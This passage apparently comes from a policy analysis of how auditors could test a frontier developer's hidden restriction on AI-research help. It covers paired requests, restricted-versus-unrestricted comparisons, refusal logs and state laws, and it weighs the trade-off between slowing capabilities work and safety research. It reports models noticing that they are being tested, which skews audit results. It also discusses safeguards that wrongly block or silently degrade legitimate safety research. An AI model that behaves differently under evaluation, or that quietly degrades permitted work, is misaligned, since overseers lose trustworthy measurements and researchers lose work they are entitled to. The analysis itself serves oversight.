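In a paired test, the auditor sends two requests that are identical except for the user's stated purpose or employer. One user might want a training loop for a study of filtered data, and the other might want the same loop for a commercial model. The refusal study by Souly and colleagues similarly varied the research goal while keeping the methods the same.

An auditor with an ordinary account can vary the stated purpose of a request. Affiliation is harder to vary, because the developer may know who the customer is from billing records or its verification programme, whatever the request says. The auditor would need accounts that belong to different kinds of organisation. Universities and companies could lend theirs, or the developer could create test accounts and treat them as if they belonged to such customers.

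Only pairs with different outcomes give evidence about which user the developer favours. If 12 pairs differ and the safety researcher does better in 10 of them, the result is fairly convincing, since a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But if only 4% of pairs differ, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to find 12 that do. Models can also answer the same request differently on different days, so the auditor should send each request several times.

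Varying the requester's affiliation is the best available test of commercial motives, because different motives for a restriction predict different results. If the developer is mainly concerned about weak safeguards, it should block a careless rival more often than a careful one, and a careless noncommercial lab as often as a careless rival. If it wants to protect its lead, it should block both rivals about equally and the noncommercial lab less often. A classifier that reads only the request may treat them all alike, in which case evidence of motive would have to come from which subjects the developer chose to restrict and from its internal records of why.

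Paired tests are less reliable for trained dispositions, because a model may detect the test and help more or less than it otherwise would. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. The figures for Opus 4.5 Preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. Such mentions are easier to find with access to the model's reasoning. The institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5, so its finding that GPT-5 never mentioned a test is weaker evidence.

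### Restricted and unrestricted models

Neither of these tests would detect silent degradation if the auditor counted only refusals and notices. To detect it, the auditor has to give the same tasks to the public model and to a version without the safeguard, then compare how often each succeeds.

Only the developer can provide the unrestricted version. Developers have already done this for cybersecurity testing. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes testing OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Fable and Mythos are an obvious pair to compare because they share an underlying model. However, organisations apply for Mythos to do cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The auditor would therefore first have to confirm that its copy also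 lacked the restriction on frontier model development.

The number of tasks depends on the size of the difference. At 5% significance (a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equally good) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates.

| Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Tasks per model |
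|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | about 36 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% | 78.5% | about 11,500 |

The last row shows the earlier example of silent degradation, in which success fell from 80% to 50% on 5% of a safety researcher's requests. That lowered overall success by only 1.5 percentage points.

A single user is very unlikely to notice this. Someone who gives the model ten tasks each working day would take about five months to reach 1,090. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so the model would be two versions out of date by then. The user's tasks also vary in difficulty from week to week, and they have no unrestricted model for comparison.

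An institution could afford the audit. If each task used 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, it would cost $2.40 to run on either Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Running 1,090 tasks on both models would cost about $5,200, and running 11,500 on both would cost about $55,000. Long agentic tasks would cost much more.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Because both models attempt the same tasks, the auditor can often use a smaller sample by analyzing only the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the restricted model fails but the other succeeds on 8% of all tasks, and the reverse happens on 3%. The difference is still five points, but about 340 tasks in total would be enough to detect it. The auditor could reduce that number further by concentrating on subjects near the line, though the result would then apply only to those subjects.

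Scoring errors can hide a small difference or create a false one. Souly and colleagues used a language model to look for sabotage of research, and every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. For research code, the auditor should use automatic checks where possible and have people review a sample of the other scores. The reviewers should not know which model produced the work.

### Refusal logs and appeals

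Test sets show only how the classifier handles the auditor's own requests. The auditor needs the developer's records of flagged requests, along with any complaints or appeals, to learn what happens to real users. The auditor could estimate the share of flags that are correct to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 flagged requests. If the logs also record the user's organisation, the auditor can estimate how many of the wrongful blocks affect safety researchers.

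Of the four tests, this one requires the most sensitive access, because the logs contain customers' code and unpublished research. Some customers keep the data on their own infrastructure, so the auditor would need their permission as well. Even with access, the auditor may not be able to tell a request's purpose from its text. The auditor could contact a sample of blocked users and ask what they were working on, although some would have a reason to lie.

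Appeals are useful but unrepresentative. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so a 40% success rate among appeals does not mean that 40% of blocks were wrong. A blocked student may switch to another model and never appeal. If the model silently degraded its answers instead of blocking requests, users would not know to appeal, and the developer's internal log would be the only record of the mistakes.

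The developer should also keep a record of changes to the restriction, with the date, the reason and the person who approved each one. An auditor could then check whether each change followed new evidence of risk or a competitor's product release. Timing alone would not prove a commercial motive, since a competitor's release can also change the risk.

### Government institutes and independent evaluators

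The UK institute is a strong candidate to run an audit, because it already tests whether models refuse safety research and has had access to unrestricted versions. But an audit has to include the version customers use. The institute's June 2026 test for the Fable 5 system card was on Mythos 5, so it could not show how often Fable 5's classifiers blocked safety work.

The institute's access also depends on companies and on the US government. In early September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that this raised fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models.

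On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which may also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1.

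The US soon withdrew the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Telegraph report on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep testing models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

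If the institute lost early access, it could still audit a public model after launch by buying an account and running the labelled tasks and some of the paired requests. But it would lose the chance to find a problem before customers did, and without the developer's help it could not compare the model with an unrestricted version or read the logs.

Independent evaluators such as METR could also audit the line. They have relevant technical skills, but they too depend on the developer's permission, and the developer may decide what they can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. An evaluator should therefore agree with the developer in advance on a short list of figures it may publish whatever the results, such as the false positive rate on safety tasks.

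### What state laws cover

State law could give auditors access that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as very similar except that Illinois requires audits. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

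California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must list "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. A restriction on using the model for frontier model development seems to fit that description. Large developers must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing those risks.

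But the law sets no limit on wrongful blocks and doesn't require developers to count them. A developer can also meet the disclosure requirement within a longer document, such as a system card. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguards this way, so that launch might well have met the requirement.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same disclosure duties. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The act creates no private right to sue, so a researcher whose work the model wrongly blocked could not sue the developer under it.

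Neither state requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's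 report within 30 days of receiving it.

An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's section on risk frameworks and transparency reports, which includes the list of restrictions on use. So the auditor could find that a developer had left out a restriction it was applying. It is much less clear whether the auditor could demand a test of how often the classifier blocks safety research.

All three laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Helping a rival write a training loop is far from any of these. If a developer's framework lists its research restriction as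 a protection against catastrophic risk, the Illinois auditor can check whether the developer applies it as described. If the developer instead presents it as enforcement of its terms of service, the auditor has little reason to look at it.

The ban on false statements has a similar gap. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It probably wouldn't cover a misleading description of a purely commercial restriction.

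The three laws at least do not discourage developers from sharing unrestricted models with auditors. Giving a third party access mainly to evaluate a model does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a new transparency report. None of the laws requires developers to give auditors this access to test a research restriction, though a legislature could add that requirement.

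### Keeping the tests secret

A developer could object that publishing the tests would help people evade the safeguard. If an auditor released 300 requests with the classifier's decision on each, a rival could see which features distinguished the blocked requests and reword its own to resemble the allowed ones. A developer could also train its classifier on the published requests, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones.

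Both problems are reasons to keep the test set private and publish only overall rates, such as the share of interpretability tasks or small pretraining studies that the classifier blocked. These rates would help a rival very little. Anyone can already send a request to see whether a visible safeguard blocks it, which is far more useful for evading the safeguard than an average over many requests. The concern about helping rivals is stronger for hidden safeguards, because even an average could confirm that one exists, but confirming this is one of the main purposes of the audit.

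Keeping the tasks from the developer is harder, since its servers receive every request. The auditor can spread the tests over accounts that do not reveal who is testing, and write new tasks for each round. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set in advance, which is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the tasks but stops matching if anyone changes them. Once the developer has replaced the classifier, the auditor can release the old tasks so that other researchers can check the fingerprint and the labels.

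Keeping some results secret is also reasonable, but it matters who decides what to remove. The Illinois act lets the developer redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires it to describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. Publishing a classifier's false positive rate for safety researchers would reveal almost nothing about how to evade it, so a developer would struggle to justify removing that rate on security grounds.

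## Whether an imperfect line is worth drawing

An audit can measure how often a restriction blocks alignment research and how often it blocks capabilities research. Whether the restriction does more good than harm also depends on who can get the same help elsewhere and on what determines when dangerous AI systems arrive.

### A simple model

Suppose that with the fallback model, safety research and capabilities research each produce one unit of work a month. The developer's best model raises both by the same proportion, g. A restriction removes a share d of this extra work from capabilities research and a share f from safety research:

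monthly safety work = 1 + g(1 − f)

monthly capabilities work = 1 + g(1 − d)

The ratio of safety work to capabilities work rises whenever d is greater than f, but any f above zero reduces the total amount of safety work, however large d is.

Suppose an AI model's help raises a field's output from 1 unit a month to 1.5, and a restriction withholds that help from 60% of capabilities work and, by mistake, from 10% of safety work. Safety research then produces 1.45 units a month and capabilities research 1.2. The ratio of safety to capabilities output is 21% higher than without the restriction, but safety researchers get 3% less done.

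Suppose that dangerous systems arrive once the field has done 30 units of capabilities work. Without the restriction, this takes 20 months, and safety researchers do 30 units of their own work in that time. With the restriction, it takes 25 months, and they do about 36 units, six more than without it. But if a rival unaffected by the restriction will build such systems in 20 months anyway, safety researchers do only 29 units under the restriction, one fewer than without it.

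*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to care about the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. It uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of capabilities that people can handle safely while other research pushes the capability frontier outwards. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so they have done less safety work by the time they reach the next. On this view, losing some safety research is acceptable if withholding help with capabilities research slows the frontier.

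In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a case where the date matters more. A regulator can delay each advance by at most 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. In the main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger from the final model almost six times. This would take about 17 months even with all of the company's computing power, and the company has 30 months in total. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from judgements in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the deadline and the amount of safety work are both fixed, a better ratio does not help, and losing 3% of safety output makes the target harder to reach. Delay also adds risk in this model, because a dangerous system can do harm in every month it is in use.

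Most real cases lie between these extremes, because a restriction reaches only part of each field. Let w be the share of capabilities research that it reaches, and v the share of safety research. The ratio then rises only if

w × d > v × f

With the figures above, a restriction that reaches all safety research improves the ratio only if it also reaches more than a sixth of capabilities research. That may be hard to achieve, because frontier developers have their own models, while safety researchers at universities and nonprofits depend on the models they can buy. Anthropic's restriction also covers only a few subjects, so its d across all capabilities research is probably far below 0.6. Its f may be very small too.

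### If the two fields do not speed up equally

The model assumes that AI helps both fields by the same proportion, but safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to score. Suppose the best AI model adds 20% to safety work and 50% to capabilities work. If safety researchers lose a tenth of their gain, their output falls by less than 2%, and the restriction needs to affect only 8% of capabilities research to improve the ratio. The case for withholding is therefore stronger if AI models help capabilities research more.

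On the other hand, f may understate what safety researchers lose. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for automated alignment in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. They hope each new generation will be only slightly more capable than the one that studies it. If the safeguard moves a safety researcher to an older model, the gap between that model and the one being studied is larger, and the older model may be unable to solve some problems however long it works on them.

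### What rivals can use instead

A restriction removes only the help that its targets cannot get elsewhere. One substitute is an open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, matched the level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Anyone can therefore download a model that, on this index, roughly matches Fable 5, the model whose help Anthropic first restricted in June.

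Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Public scores may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. None of these figures measures the gap in building training infrastructure, which could be larger or smaller. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

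Substitutes reduce both the benefit and the harm of a restriction. Suppose an open model provides 70% of the work that the best model would have added. Blocking a request therefore removes only 30% as much work as before, so d falls from 0.6 to 0.18 and f from 0.1 to 0.03. The ratio rises by 5% instead of 21%, and safety output falls by 1% instead of 3%.

But the lag depends partly on access to the leading models. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. This is because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. If so, Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation may hold rivals back more than its restriction on research help does.

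### The developer's own use

Anthropic can keep using its best models for its own frontier research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the filing for the company's share sale, which shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Of these, the public safeguards cover only the free users.

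Suppose an AI developer and a rival each do 1.5 units of capabilities work a month with the developer's model, and a dangerous system takes 30 units. The developer then restricts the rival's use of the model, which cuts the rival's output to 1.2 units a month. The developer still reaches 30 units after 20 months, when the rival has done 24 and needs five more months to catch up. The restriction therefore delays the second dangerous system but not the first.

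This could still reduce the danger if the rival is careless, which is close to Anthropic's stated concern. But it gives safety researchers no more time before the first such system exists. The restriction is therefore easier to defend as a way to influence who leads than as a way to slow the field, and it has little influence on who leads if the rival has a good model of its own.

### Concentration of power

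A policy that mainly affects who leads can also concentrate power. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that a few people at one company had decided which uses of frontier AI were permissible, and compares the policy to pulling up a ladder behind them. The full argument has five steps:

1. The best models substantially speed up AI development.
2. Their developer uses them freely for this purpose but restricts everyone else.
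3. The others cannot get comparable help elsewhere.
4. The developer's lead therefore grows.
5. A large enough lead gives the developer power that nobody else can check.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the first premise. However, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes in a report on automated AI research that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in overall capability as of August 2026. The second premise is true of Anthropic, though only for a few subjects.

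The claim that others cannot get comparable help is the weakest, since open-weight models are only months behind. But the same lag could matter more in future. If automated research let a company make a year's progress in three months, a rival three months behind would be behind by a year of progress at today's pace.

IFP warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and public ones could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative but notes that companies have often used such imbalances to cause harm. A company is still subject to courts and governments, so the last step of the objection requires a lead large enough to weaken them. Anthropic's current restriction can't create such a lead by itself, because it is narrow and researchers can easily use other models instead. The objection would be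 much stronger against a broad restriction by a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's.

One reply is that unequal access may be safer if the leader is more careful than its rivals. A careful leader can delay a release, test for longer or use its lead to do alignment research, but not for long if a careless rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he now also argues that AI companies must slow their capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up.

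This reply works only if the leader is more careful and uses its lead for safety. If it uses the lead to build the next model sooner, the unequal access adds no safety. Outsiders have limited means of checking either condition. IFP cites recent cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that frontier companies already struggle to monitor and control new models.

Holding rivals back might also make them less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. Players in an experiment lack a company's lawyers and reputation, but a laboratory that cannot get the best research tools has a similar reason to cut testing. The reply therefore has to account for both the caution that a lead allows the leader and the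 caution that everyone else may abandon.

### The case for general access

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that safety depends on people outside a few companies understanding the technology, and that safeguards should rest on research shared between companies and the public. Understanding AI reports that critics had a similar worry that Anthropic's original policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, went further and wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity" (Goldman).

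Outside scrutiny is the most practical of these reasons. If Anthropic reports that its best model can speed up pretraining research by a certain amount, an outside group needs the same help from the model to check the figure. If the safeguard triggers, the group's test measures the fallback instead. A university group may also find it hard to repeat a safety method that Anthropic's staff develop with an unrestricted model, especially if the method involves distributed training.

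General access to a paid model would not make such work fully reproducible, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Open weights would solve this, since anyone could run the same model years later. But the UK's AISI warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The case for offering help with AI research through the developer's own servers is therefore stronger, because safeguards against hacking and biological weapons can stay in place. In the simple model, removing only the research restriction brings f to zero but also gives up any benefit from d, which may be small if rivals have good substitutes.

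### Other ways to the same end

A developer or government could also try to improve the balance between safety and capabilities without sorting customers' requests. The table applies the earlier figures to two such policies, on the assumption that the leading developer determines when dangerous systems arrive. The effect sizes are invented.

| Policy | Safety work per month | Leader's capabilities work per month | Safety work done before the leader reaches 30 units |
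|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Restriction on customers only | 1.45 | 1.5 | 29 |
| Extra resources that raise safety work by 10% | 1.65 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Limit on capabilities research that includes the leader | 1.5 | 1.2 | 37.5 |

#### More resources for safety researchers

Extra computing power or model access for safety researchers raises both the total amount of safety work and its ratio to capabilities work. Mistakes also do less damage than under a restriction, because a grant to the wrong team wastes resources but does not stop anyone else's project. The main drawback is that the extra safety work can spill over into capabilities research.

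In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on a project called Superalignment, over four years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes that strategy as now abandoned, so a voluntary pledge may guarantee little. The AI Futures Project proposes a legal minimum for safety computing that companies could meet by donating to outside safety nonprofits. Such donations would help the researchers who depend most on public models.

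#### Limits on the largest training runs

A limit on training runs would bind the leading developer and its rivals, and inspectors would need to know the size of a run but not its purpose. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Semafor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

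In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei's second essay on the subject includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its principles for legislation (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These are requests and proposals, and the state laws on frontier AI do not limit the size of training runs.

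The AI Futures Project also suggests a rule that nearly reverses Anthropic's policy. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for their own AI research. The public would then probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, so the developer would lose the advantage that worries critics. But auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities counted as AI research. An exemption for safety research would also require them to distinguish it from capabilities research, and the project would drop the exemption if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

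#### A fixed share of AI labour for safety

AI labour runs on computing power, so a developer can commit a share of that power to safety research. Such a commitment applies to the developer's internal research, which a restriction on customers does not affect. A small transfer can have a large effect because safety research starts with little computing power. Gan starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Moving five percentage points from capabilities to safety doubles the computing power for safety and cuts that for capabilities by a tenth. If the output of each field grows with the square root of its computing power, safety output rises by 41% and capabilities output falls by 5%.

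Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which companies have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities.

A company could meet such a quota by relabelling capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, the project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they count towards the quota, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capabilities research would then pay its full cost but share the benefit with competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and the experiments would then reveal less about the models people use. The project therefore suggests starting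 at about 5%, which is low enough to be harmless even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising the quota if the work proves useful.

Gan estimates the effect of giving safety research a larger share of computing power in a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Raising safety's share from 5% to about 15%, by giving customers less, lowers the chance to 58%. Doing more of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51% with no further loss to customers, because early findings protect against every later model. These results depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, but spillover, the extent to which safety work advances capabilities, matters more than most of the other unknowns. Without spillover, a division of computing power fixed in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with full knowledge.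 With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points, so a regulator would need to measure spillover and adjust safety's share as it learned more.
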